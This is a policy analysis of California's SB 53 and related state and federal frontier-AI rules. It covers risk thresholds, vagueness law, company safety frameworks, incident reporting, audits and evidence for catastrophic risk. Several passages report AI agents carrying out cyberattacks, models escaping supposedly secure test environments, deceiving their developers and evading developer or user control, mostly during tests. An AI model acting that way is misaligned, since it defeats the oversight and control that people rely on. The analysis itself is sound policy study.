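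That principle is hard to apply to general-purpose models. One customer may use a model to write menus while another connects the same model to a water plant, and the developer may not know about either. Like SB 1047, SB 53 does not consider the setting in which a model is used, and it has the same computing threshold. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, probably because its duties were much lighter.

### Marginal risk as the test for choosing harms

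After the veto, Newsom commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. When the group reported in June 2025, the Governor of California (2025) noted that the state was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies.

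Bommasani and colleagues described the group's test for choosing harms in its report. Regulators would estimate the risk with the model and subtract the risk without it to get the marginal risk. If 2 in 100 would-be poisoners could succeed using a search engine and 5 in 100 could succeed using a model, the marginal risk would be 3 in 100. If 30 in 100 could succeed either way, the danger would be much greater but the marginal risk would be zero. Regulating the model would not help in that case, though controlling the sale of poisons might.

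How much risk a model adds depends on what regulators compare it with. If they compared each new model with the previous year's, and each added one percentage point to the poisoners' chances, no single model would look alarming. But after six years, the latest model would add six points compared with a search engine. SB 53 avoids this problem in its exemption for public information, which doesn't cover information available only from another foundation model. But a developer may then have to manage a risk that a rival's freely downloadable model already creates, in which case its precautions might protect nobody.

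The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee applied this test when it argued that each of SB 53's three routes to harm involved a capability that had previously required expert knowledge. That argument holds for biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but extortion and theft often require no expertise. The committee also argued that models, unlike earlier technologies, can now act with little or no human prompting, which is a stronger argument for those crimes.

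### How SB 53 used the other recommendations

The table compares the group's main recommendations with the enacted law.

| Working Group's advice | What SB 53 does | What the final law omits or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models by marginal risk | Requires a material contribution to the harm; excludes information already public | No measure of how much added risk is enough |
| Use thresholds that officials can revise | Sets computing and revenue thresholds; requires yearly advice on changing them | The Attorney General's power to change the definition of a covered developer |
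| Disclose risks, safeguards and how they relate | Requires published frameworks and reports on new models | Any set standard for the content |
| Oversee models used inside the company | Requires regular risk summaries for the Office of Emergency Services | Public access to the summaries |
| Combine mandatory and voluntary incident reports | Requires reports from developers; accepts reports from the public | Some incidents that cause no injury |
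| Use outside evaluators | Requires developers to describe how they use them | Independent audits, planned from 2030 |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects certain employees | Contractors |

The group did not recommend a single threshold. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which by default treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would meet the European default but fall outside most of California's law. European regulators can also consider other measures, such as test results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to risky models that fall below the numerical thresholds.

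Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers be able to replace the measures as well as update the numbers. For example, computing power could become a poor measure if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with much less of it. California would then need another measure, such as performance on tests of dangerous abilities.

The group wanted developers to publish their *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, along with the steps taken to follow the framework. A company could apparently report that its model scored 62% on a virology test and that it had added a filter, without explaining why the filter was enough. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions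 as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The incident reporting system follows the group's advice more closely. The group wanted mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users, because users may notice problems that developers miss. The Office of Emergency Services must review every developer's report but can choose whether to review reports from the public, including users such as hospitals.

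*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. These checks were weak when SB 53 passed because the legislature had removed the planned audits. Ziosi et al. acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The state must also decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be and which incidents to investigate first. Co-author Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which supported the law.

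### The argument that regulators chose the wrong harms

Other critics accepted that AI needed regulation but thought SB 1047 targeted the wrong harms. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a California representative and the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, argued in a letter to the bill's author, state Senator Scott Wiener, that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes made without consent.

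The May 2025 background paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives many examples of the harms Lofgren had in mind. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adopted software to predict which families social workers should investigate for mistreating children. Its developers had trained it only on data from low-income families who used public services, so it flagged such families disproportionately. Software used in health care gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick White patients because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients. Toronto officials used software to predict when bacteria made beaches unsafe, but the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe.

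The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites a 2023 study of 47 programs that predicted individual people's behaviour or outcomes in fields such as criminal justice, health care and education. The researchers found that such tools frequently fell well short of their claimed benefits. They concluded that the burden of proof should be reversed, so that those who build and use the tools have to show that they are not harmful. Their argument rests on a record of failure, while supporters of a similar burden for catastrophic risk usually argue from uncertainty and from how severe the harm could be.

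SB 53 cannot deal with most of the harms on Lofgren's list. If a hiring program unfairly rejected 200,000 applicants, it might not physically injure anyone, and each rejection would probably count as a separate incident. Lowering the casualty threshold from 50 people to 5 would make no difference, so a legislature that wants to prevent discrimination needs a different kind of law.

One alternative is the EU's AI Act, which bases many systems' duties on how people use them and sorts risk into four categories, from minimal to unacceptable. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess its risks, use high-quality data and arrange for human oversight. This approach is closer to what Newsom asked for in his veto message. It also lets regulators use evidence from previous failures in the same setting. But a developer may not foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the EU also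 has separate rules for such models.

Lofgren's argument is strongest if legislators have time for only one major AI law or if companies have few safety staff. California has since passed both kinds of law, covering deepfakes, privacy and children's chatbots as well as frontier models, and Newsom signed dozens more technology bills in September 2026. Strong evidence of harm also does not guarantee strict rules. Colorado repealed its duty of care against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, even though discrimination by software was well documented.

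### Who can revise the criteria

Under SB 1047, a Board of Frontier Models would have adopted regulations changing which models the law covered. An early version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General similar power over the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version leaves such changes to the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology.

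The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and it stopped accepting public comments for them in June 2026. Its document *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including international standards and the views of industry, academics and open-source developers. The department must also adopt any definition in federal law or regulation that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

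The law also favours definitions that are simple to apply. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would probably do poorly on this requirement, as well as on advance notice and outside verification. One based on computing power does better on all three, because a company can plan its computing budget in advance but may not know what a model can do until it has built it.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that SB 53's value will depend partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including some that are no longer at the frontier. For example, if the cost of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $10 million, many more companies could afford to cross the threshold with models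 that were by then ordinary.

The Office of Emergency Services cannot change the definition of catastrophic risk, but it can influence how companies apply it. If it regularly questioned reports of minor incidents, developers would probably stop sending them. It can also share reports with the governor, the legislature and other state agencies. Its yearly summaries, due starting in January 2027, could give legislators their first official count of critical safety incidents.

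New York's regulators have more room to clarify the criteria. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large frontier developers and report annually. The department could probably use its rulemaking power to explain when a risk is "material" without a new law. It could not lower the casualty threshold, because an agency's rules cannot contradict the statute.

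In Illinois, the Attorney General can shape the criteria by choosing which cases to bring. If the first case concerned a developer that failed to report an accident injuring 30 people, a judge might have to decide whether harm below the casualty threshold could still count as harm from a catastrophic risk. Other developers would study the ruling, even if it did not bind courts in later cases.

Attorneys general can also sue without waiting for revised criteria. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks its agents carried out.

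### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom revisited the criteria after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies. In September 2026 he issued an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Through the order, he convened four experts to recommend changes to state law: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. He also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws on outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

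The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more safety incidents and develop verified ways to shut down their models.
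- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Several proposals would restore provisions the legislature removed from SB 53. They would require outside checks and again protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

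The state would license the independent testers and could revoke a licence if a tester lost its independence or lacked technical skill. It would also consider assigning testers to companies rather than letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Assigning testers could reduce that pressure, because a tester would be less likely to lose its next job over a critical report.

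Under California's proposal, state officials could order a shutdown if they had strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure needed to remove the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model, so the model would stay available while the court decided, whereas under California's proposal it would normally be switched off.

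Accounts differ on which companies the standards would cover. The Governor of California says that "all AI companies" would have to follow them, while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. If the first is right, the standards could apply to a ten-person start-up that SB 53 does not cover. Legislators would have to settle this in a bill.

Newsom's administration justified the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped supposedly secure test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. These incidents are closer to the empirical evidence Newsom had asked for in 2024. None is known to have caused harm on the scale of SB 53's thresholds, so they are better evidence of how a catastrophe could happen than of how likely one is.

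Less evidence supports the proposed power to limit recursive self-improvement. Developers already use AI for much of their research, but that is different from a model designing its successor by itself. Such a limit would restrict a method of building AI before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. The panel also recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give the state evidence about whether it needed a limit.

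These recommendations have no legal force without legislation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign any that pass. Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

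### Whether states or the federal government should decide

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November 2026.

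The order rests on the theory that a company deceives its customers if it changes a truthful answer to satisfy a state law, which would put the state law in conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. The theory fits SB 53 poorly, because that law requires companies to publish documents and report incidents but does not dictate what their models must output. It is a bigger threat to laws against algorithmic discrimination, and the order singled out Colorado's 2024 act. If courts accept the theory, states may find it harder to regulate the present harms that Lofgren wanted legislators to address. But a policy statement would not bind the courts, and a judge could reject the FTC's reasoning.

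Congress has clearer authority to override state laws. A federal law can set a *floor*, a minimum that states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which prevents them from requiring more. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and California gave them 48 hours. Developers in California would have 48 hours if the federal rule were a floor and 15 days if it were a ceiling.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) shifted to a federal floor in November 2026, which would let California keep its definition of catastrophic risk and add stricter duties. Newsom also wants a floor, and asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least not to prevent states from going further. Under a floor, companies may still have to follow several sets of rules, but states remain free to respond if federal standards fall behind the technology.

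Even after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 elections, a strong federal law would be difficult to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says the party has 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. Wiblin, who favours stronger rules, thinks a bill could probably overcome a filibuster but that overriding a veto would be hard. He sees signs that narrower measures, including mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections, might get enough votes to survive a veto.

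## Whether the criteria can be applied consistently

Companies, auditors and judges will have to apply the criteria to particular models, whichever government writes them. When trade groups call the criteria subjective, they are in effect predicting that these people will reach different answers from the same facts. Courts have long experience with open-ended wording and accept much of it. The danger levels that developers set for themselves are harder to apply than most of the statutory wording.

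### When a law is too vague to enforce

The vagueness doctrine, which NetChoice invoked against Connecticut's bill, requires laws to give fair notice of what they prohibit and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In 1971, the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by. People differ about what annoys them, so nobody could know in advance what was illegal, and the police could arrest anyone they disliked.

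The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in laws that regulate business. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an Illinois village's rule that anyone selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs needed a licence. The Court upheld the rule, reasoning that economic regulations usually cover a narrow subject, that businesses can be expected to read the law before they act, and that they can often ask officials what it means. It also tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal laws. Because the shop sued before the village had enforced the rule against it, it had to show that the rule was vague in all its applications.

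On this reasoning, a challenge to the whole of SB 53 would probably fail. Its heavier duties fall on a few large companies with lawyers to advise them, and its penalties are civil. Some of its duties, such as publishing a framework, are also clear.

Developers would have two better arguments. The first is that courts apply a stricter test when a vague law threatens free speech, and SB 53 compels companies to publish documents and penalises misleading statements. The second comes from *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its danger, and decide how much danger was enough. A developer could say that "foreseeable and material risk" requires similar guesswork about imaginary attacks. But the Court also wrote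 that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and California could reply that its law concerns an actual model and what a company did with it.

### How courts give open-ended words a meaning

Words such as "reasonable" become clearer as courts apply them. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most of the industry did not supply radios either, but the court decided that following common practice was not always enough. After that ruling, other owners had a much better idea of what reasonable care required.

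Courts have also interpreted a phrase similar to "specific and substantial danger", the trade groups' main example of subjective wording. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling a newspaper that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. Federal law protected employees who disclosed a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety. In 2010 the appeals court in her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A judge could ask the same questions about an AI engineer's warning.

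These questions are easier to answer when there is a record of past harm. In 1993 the California Supreme Court held that a shopping centre had no duty to hire security guards against violent crime unless such crime was highly foreseeable. The court said this could rarely be proven without similar earlier incidents on the premises. Courts have no comparable record of AI-assisted mass killings. Judges who took this approach might hesitate to call such an attack foreseeable, although the court also said that a duty to take simple precautions could require less foreseeability than a duty to take expensive ones.

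Companies cannot use past cases to determine what counts as a "material" catastrophic risk. They may wait years for the first ruling, especially if they settle with the state before trial. New York's regulators could shorten the wait by issuing rules, but in California companies will depend mostly on the courts.

### The Colorado lawsuit ended without an answer

A lawsuit in Colorado might have tested the vagueness argument on an AI law. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, to block the 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) lists xAI's four constitutional claims: that the act restricted and compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, treated people unequally by exempting efforts to increase diversity, and was too vague.

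xAI objected that the terms "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" were vague. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes its argument that such "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement", because only the Attorney General could enforce the act. The act did define algorithmic discrimination at length, so the dispute was partly about whether that definition was clear enough. xAI also attacked the definition in its claim about unequal treatment. It further complained that the act left important details to rules the Attorney General would write later. Such rules can clarify vague wording, but only if companies see them before the duties apply.

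The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), it had never intervened in a challenge to a state AI regulation. In its announcement, the department accused Colorado of violating equal protection and did not mention vagueness. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes a wider federal complaint that also covered compelled speech, but the article does not mention vagueness either.

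No court ruled on these claims before Colorado replaced the act. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state. xAI would wait to request an injunction until Colorado had finished its rules for the act or a replacement, and Weiser would not enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on that request. The judge had not decided whether the act was constitutional, although some headlines reported that a court had blocked it. The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser scheduled a hearing on the replacement's proposed rules for 26 October, with enforcement still suspended. The case has produced no precedent on vague wording that either side could use in a dispute over frontier AI.

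### Two companies' thresholds for the same danger

SB 53 lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds, which are among the hardest terms to define. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table quotes, from that paper, the lower thresholds for chemical and biological weapons at Anthropic (as of April 2026) and OpenAI (from April 2025).

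| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Compared with what | Not specified in the threshold | The tools available in 2021 |
| Help to do what | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
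| How much harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not specified in the threshold |

Both companies are concerned about much the same danger, but a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. For example, a model might help a novice make a known toxin but give no useful advice on spreading it. That model would seem to meet OpenAI's wording, while Anthropic could argue that its threshold also requires help with deployment.

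In the report it published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the company's lower threshold. It also acknowledged that "many models already" give significant help of the kind described in its higher threshold, if the wording is read literally. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risks it was concerned about and said it would probably revise the text. If California accused a company of ignoring a threshold like this, the case could depend on whether the court read the wording literally or according to its purpose.

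The companies differ more over cyberattacks. One of OpenAI's tests is whether a model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", so applying it requires a forecast of damage. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. In April 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both completed a simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI put its model in its "High" category and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy required no response to this result, though the company could still take precautions voluntarily.

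### Most companies promise procedures, not limits

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems across the industry. It scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, most adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% for a complete, detailed commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it.

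The median score was 18%, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, so the low scores do not show that the companies were careless.

The scores on individual criteria are more relevant to consistency. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their danger thresholds, and none specified what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would far exceed SB 53's casualty threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. California could argue that a framework based on OpenAI's higher threshold fails to manage all the risks the law covers.

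Researchers often use an even higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe and describes the categories in earlier research as "fairly subjective". The statutory figures give companies a common definition, though they may be arbitrary.

Companies were more precise about what they would do than about how much risk was unacceptable. Naver, a South Korean technology company, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Amazon named the encryption standards it used. An auditor could check either commitment without estimating how likely a catastrophe was.

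xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI could, under their frameworks, consider competitors' safeguards when judging their own. The same test result could therefore lead to different precautions depending on what competitors had done.

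These scores also depend on judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Much of the gap arose because AI Lab Watch also assessed companies' safety work beyond their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which they ranked third. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

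### Attempts to replace the words with numbers

Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the companies' wording into a common measure, *expected harm*. For each kind of attack, they multiplied three estimates:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They calculated the expected harm with and without AI, then subtracted to find how much AI added. Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $240 million, so AI adds $140 million.

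Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculated that open public access to a model as capable as the best models of spring 2026 could add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with open public access.

These figures cannot show whether a model exceeds SB 53's threshold. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and left out the ways AI might help defenders. Their starting estimate could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. SB 53 also counts only damage from a single incident, but about 73% of the added harm came from phishing, basic malware and similar attacks, which mostly cause small, separate losses.

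Because of this uncertainty, Anterola and colleagues based their proposed cyber threshold on a simulated attack instead of the dollar figures. They proposed extra safeguards for any model that can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. This is much clearer than "meaningful uplift", but two auditors could still easily reach opposite conclusions if they ran only a few attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance that it fails every one falls below 1%.

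The proposal's safeguard against a single lucky run does not work as intended. The threshold applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, but one success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%.

Researchers could not propose a working threshold for biological weapons because no existing test was still difficult for the best models, accepted across the industry and broad enough to cover every step from choosing a pathogen to releasing it. They can check estimates of hacking against records of real attacks, but there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to compare with. The industry critics therefore have a point about biological weapons, because nobody can yet say consistently how much help is "significant".

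Numerical thresholds worked better for AI that speeds up AI research, which SB 53 does not list as a separate route to catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold is roughly double the normal rate of progress over a year, if AI is plausibly responsible. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both thresholds imply 12 extra months of progress, because doubling the rate for a year produces 24 months' progress in 12, and a fivefold rate produces 15 months' progress in three.

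Anterola and colleagues adopted the fivefold rate as a common minimum and tested it on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best score on an index of AI capabilities rose by 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier rate was about 16 points a year, so progress had become 2.7 times as fast, well short of the fivefold minimum. But if AI had caused the acceleration and it had lasted a year, it would have exceeded Anthropic's own threshold. A common minimum makes companies easier to compare, but it may miss acceleration that a company with a stricter threshold has promised to act on.

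### The clearest incident triggers come too late

Companies must also decide which incidents to report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It applies them to ten cases, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, then changes the facts to see when the answer changes. Five cases called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The paper uses these findings to examine the laws in place in April 2026, including SB 53.

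All but one of SB 53's reporting triggers require confirmed harm. The exception is the trigger for a model that deceives its developer. Requiring confirmed harm is a weakness when thieves steal a model's weights, because the developer may notice the theft at once but never learn of a later attack outside its own systems. By comparison, countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization without waiting for an epidemic.

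The clearest triggers in SB 53 are the least useful for preventing harm. People can usually agree on whether someone has died, but a trigger that requires a death applies too late to prevent it. The deception trigger can apply earlier, but someone must decide whether the deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk. California could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring companies to always report certain events, such as any confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

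Gomez and colleagues also criticised SB 53 for assessing each incident separately. The European Union requires financial firms to assess computer failures together if they have the same root cause. A similar rule would allow the attacks on 40 hospitals in the earlier example to be assessed together.

Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and the research team judged the cases itself. It escalated two of them partly for severity, although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, because it considered many smaller harms together. Another team might have decided differently.

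### What auditors can check

CCIA told Illinois that there were no recognised standards for auditors of frontier AI. There are international standards for AI in general. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) covers the bodies that audit them. An auditor could use these to check whether a company has assigned responsibility for risks and keeps proper records. Neither specifies when a model becomes too dangerous to release, so CCIA's objection still holds for the most important technical judgements.

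California's two new laws address other parts of the problem. AB 1405's register should make auditors easier to find, and the independent organisations under SB 813 could develop shared tests as they assess models. But registration does not prove that an auditor can judge a virology experiment. Newsom's expert panel evidently did not think the two laws were enough, since it later recommended state licences and baseline standards.

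To confirm that a developer had cut criminals' access to 1.5% of the public level, even a skilled auditor would need to know how often identity checks let impostors through and how often users got around the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues warn that some of these figures may not be public. Auditors' access is also uncertain, and none of the 12 companies Stelling and colleagues studied had promised in its framework not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

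Auditors can start with simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, which leaves some time to develop standards for the harder questions.

### Which terms are workable

The table gives a judgement on the main terms in SB 53 and in the frameworks it requires, except the computing and revenue thresholds, which are clear.

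| Term | Workable now? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Specific promises in a framework, such as a test every three months | Yes | Requiring every framework to include them |
| "Specific and substantial danger" | Mostly, because courts have applied similar words | Guidance with AI examples |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Yes after a disaster, but forecasts will differ | Publishing the assumptions behind each forecast |
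| "Single incident" | Only in simple cases | A rule for combining events with the same cause |
| "Meaningful human oversight" | Only in clear cases | Examples of what is and is not enough |
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Only in clear cases | Official examples that combine probability and severity |
| "Materially increased" risk from deception | Not yet | A list of behaviour that companies must always report |
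| "Significant" or "meaningful" help with a weapon | Not yet | An accepted test covering every step of an attack |

None of the three studies directly measured how often separate assessors agree. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so readers cannot tell from the final figures how far apart the reviewers started. A state could measure agreement cheaply by giving ten qualified teams the same framework and test results and asking each, separately, whether the model had crossed the threshold. If nine teams agreed, the complaint about subjectivity would be weak for that threshold. If they split evenly, legislators would have good reason to define the threshold more precisely before attaching a penalty to it.

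## How much evidence there now is for the risks

Even if ten teams agreed that a model had crossed a danger threshold, legislators would still need to know how likely a catastrophe would then be. The evidence for the risks has grown quickly since California passed SB 53, but it supports some claims much better than others.

People who argue about the evidence often confuse claims about capability, behaviour and harm. A *capability* claim is that a model can do something dangerous, which researchers usually try to show in a test. A *behaviour* claim is that a model has done it to someone in the real world, or that a person has used a model to do it. A *harm* claim is that people have died or lost property as a result, on the scale the law describes. The first two claims can both be true even if no one has been harmed.

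The table applies these claims to SB 53's three routes to catastrophe.

| Route | Capability | Behaviour | Harm on the statutory scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction | Strong results on written tests; no clear effect on whether novices finished the work in a laboratory | An alleged plot, but no established case | None known |
| Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Shown in simulations and against a real company | Yes, in 2026 | None known |
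| Evading the control of the developer or user | Shown at several companies | Yes, repeatedly in 2026, mostly during tests | None known |

### Biological and chemical weapons

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the best AI models outperform experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. But making a virus also takes manual skill, and a written test cannot show whether a beginner could keep human cells alive for several weeks.

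Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that doctors use in gene therapy.

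The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes, too few to show whether AI helps or hinders novices. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them. A trial would need more than 400 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%.

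The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met that standard when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, though excluding the rest could bias the comparison if having AI affected who stayed. People with AI also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

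Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it suggests that the models helped modestly.

Help with one task may barely change the final result, because someone has to succeed at all three core tasks and the chances of success at each are multiplied together. Raising the success rate for growing cells from 55% to 69%, with everything else unchanged, would raise overall successes from 5 in 100 to about 6. The DNA task remained an obstacle because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

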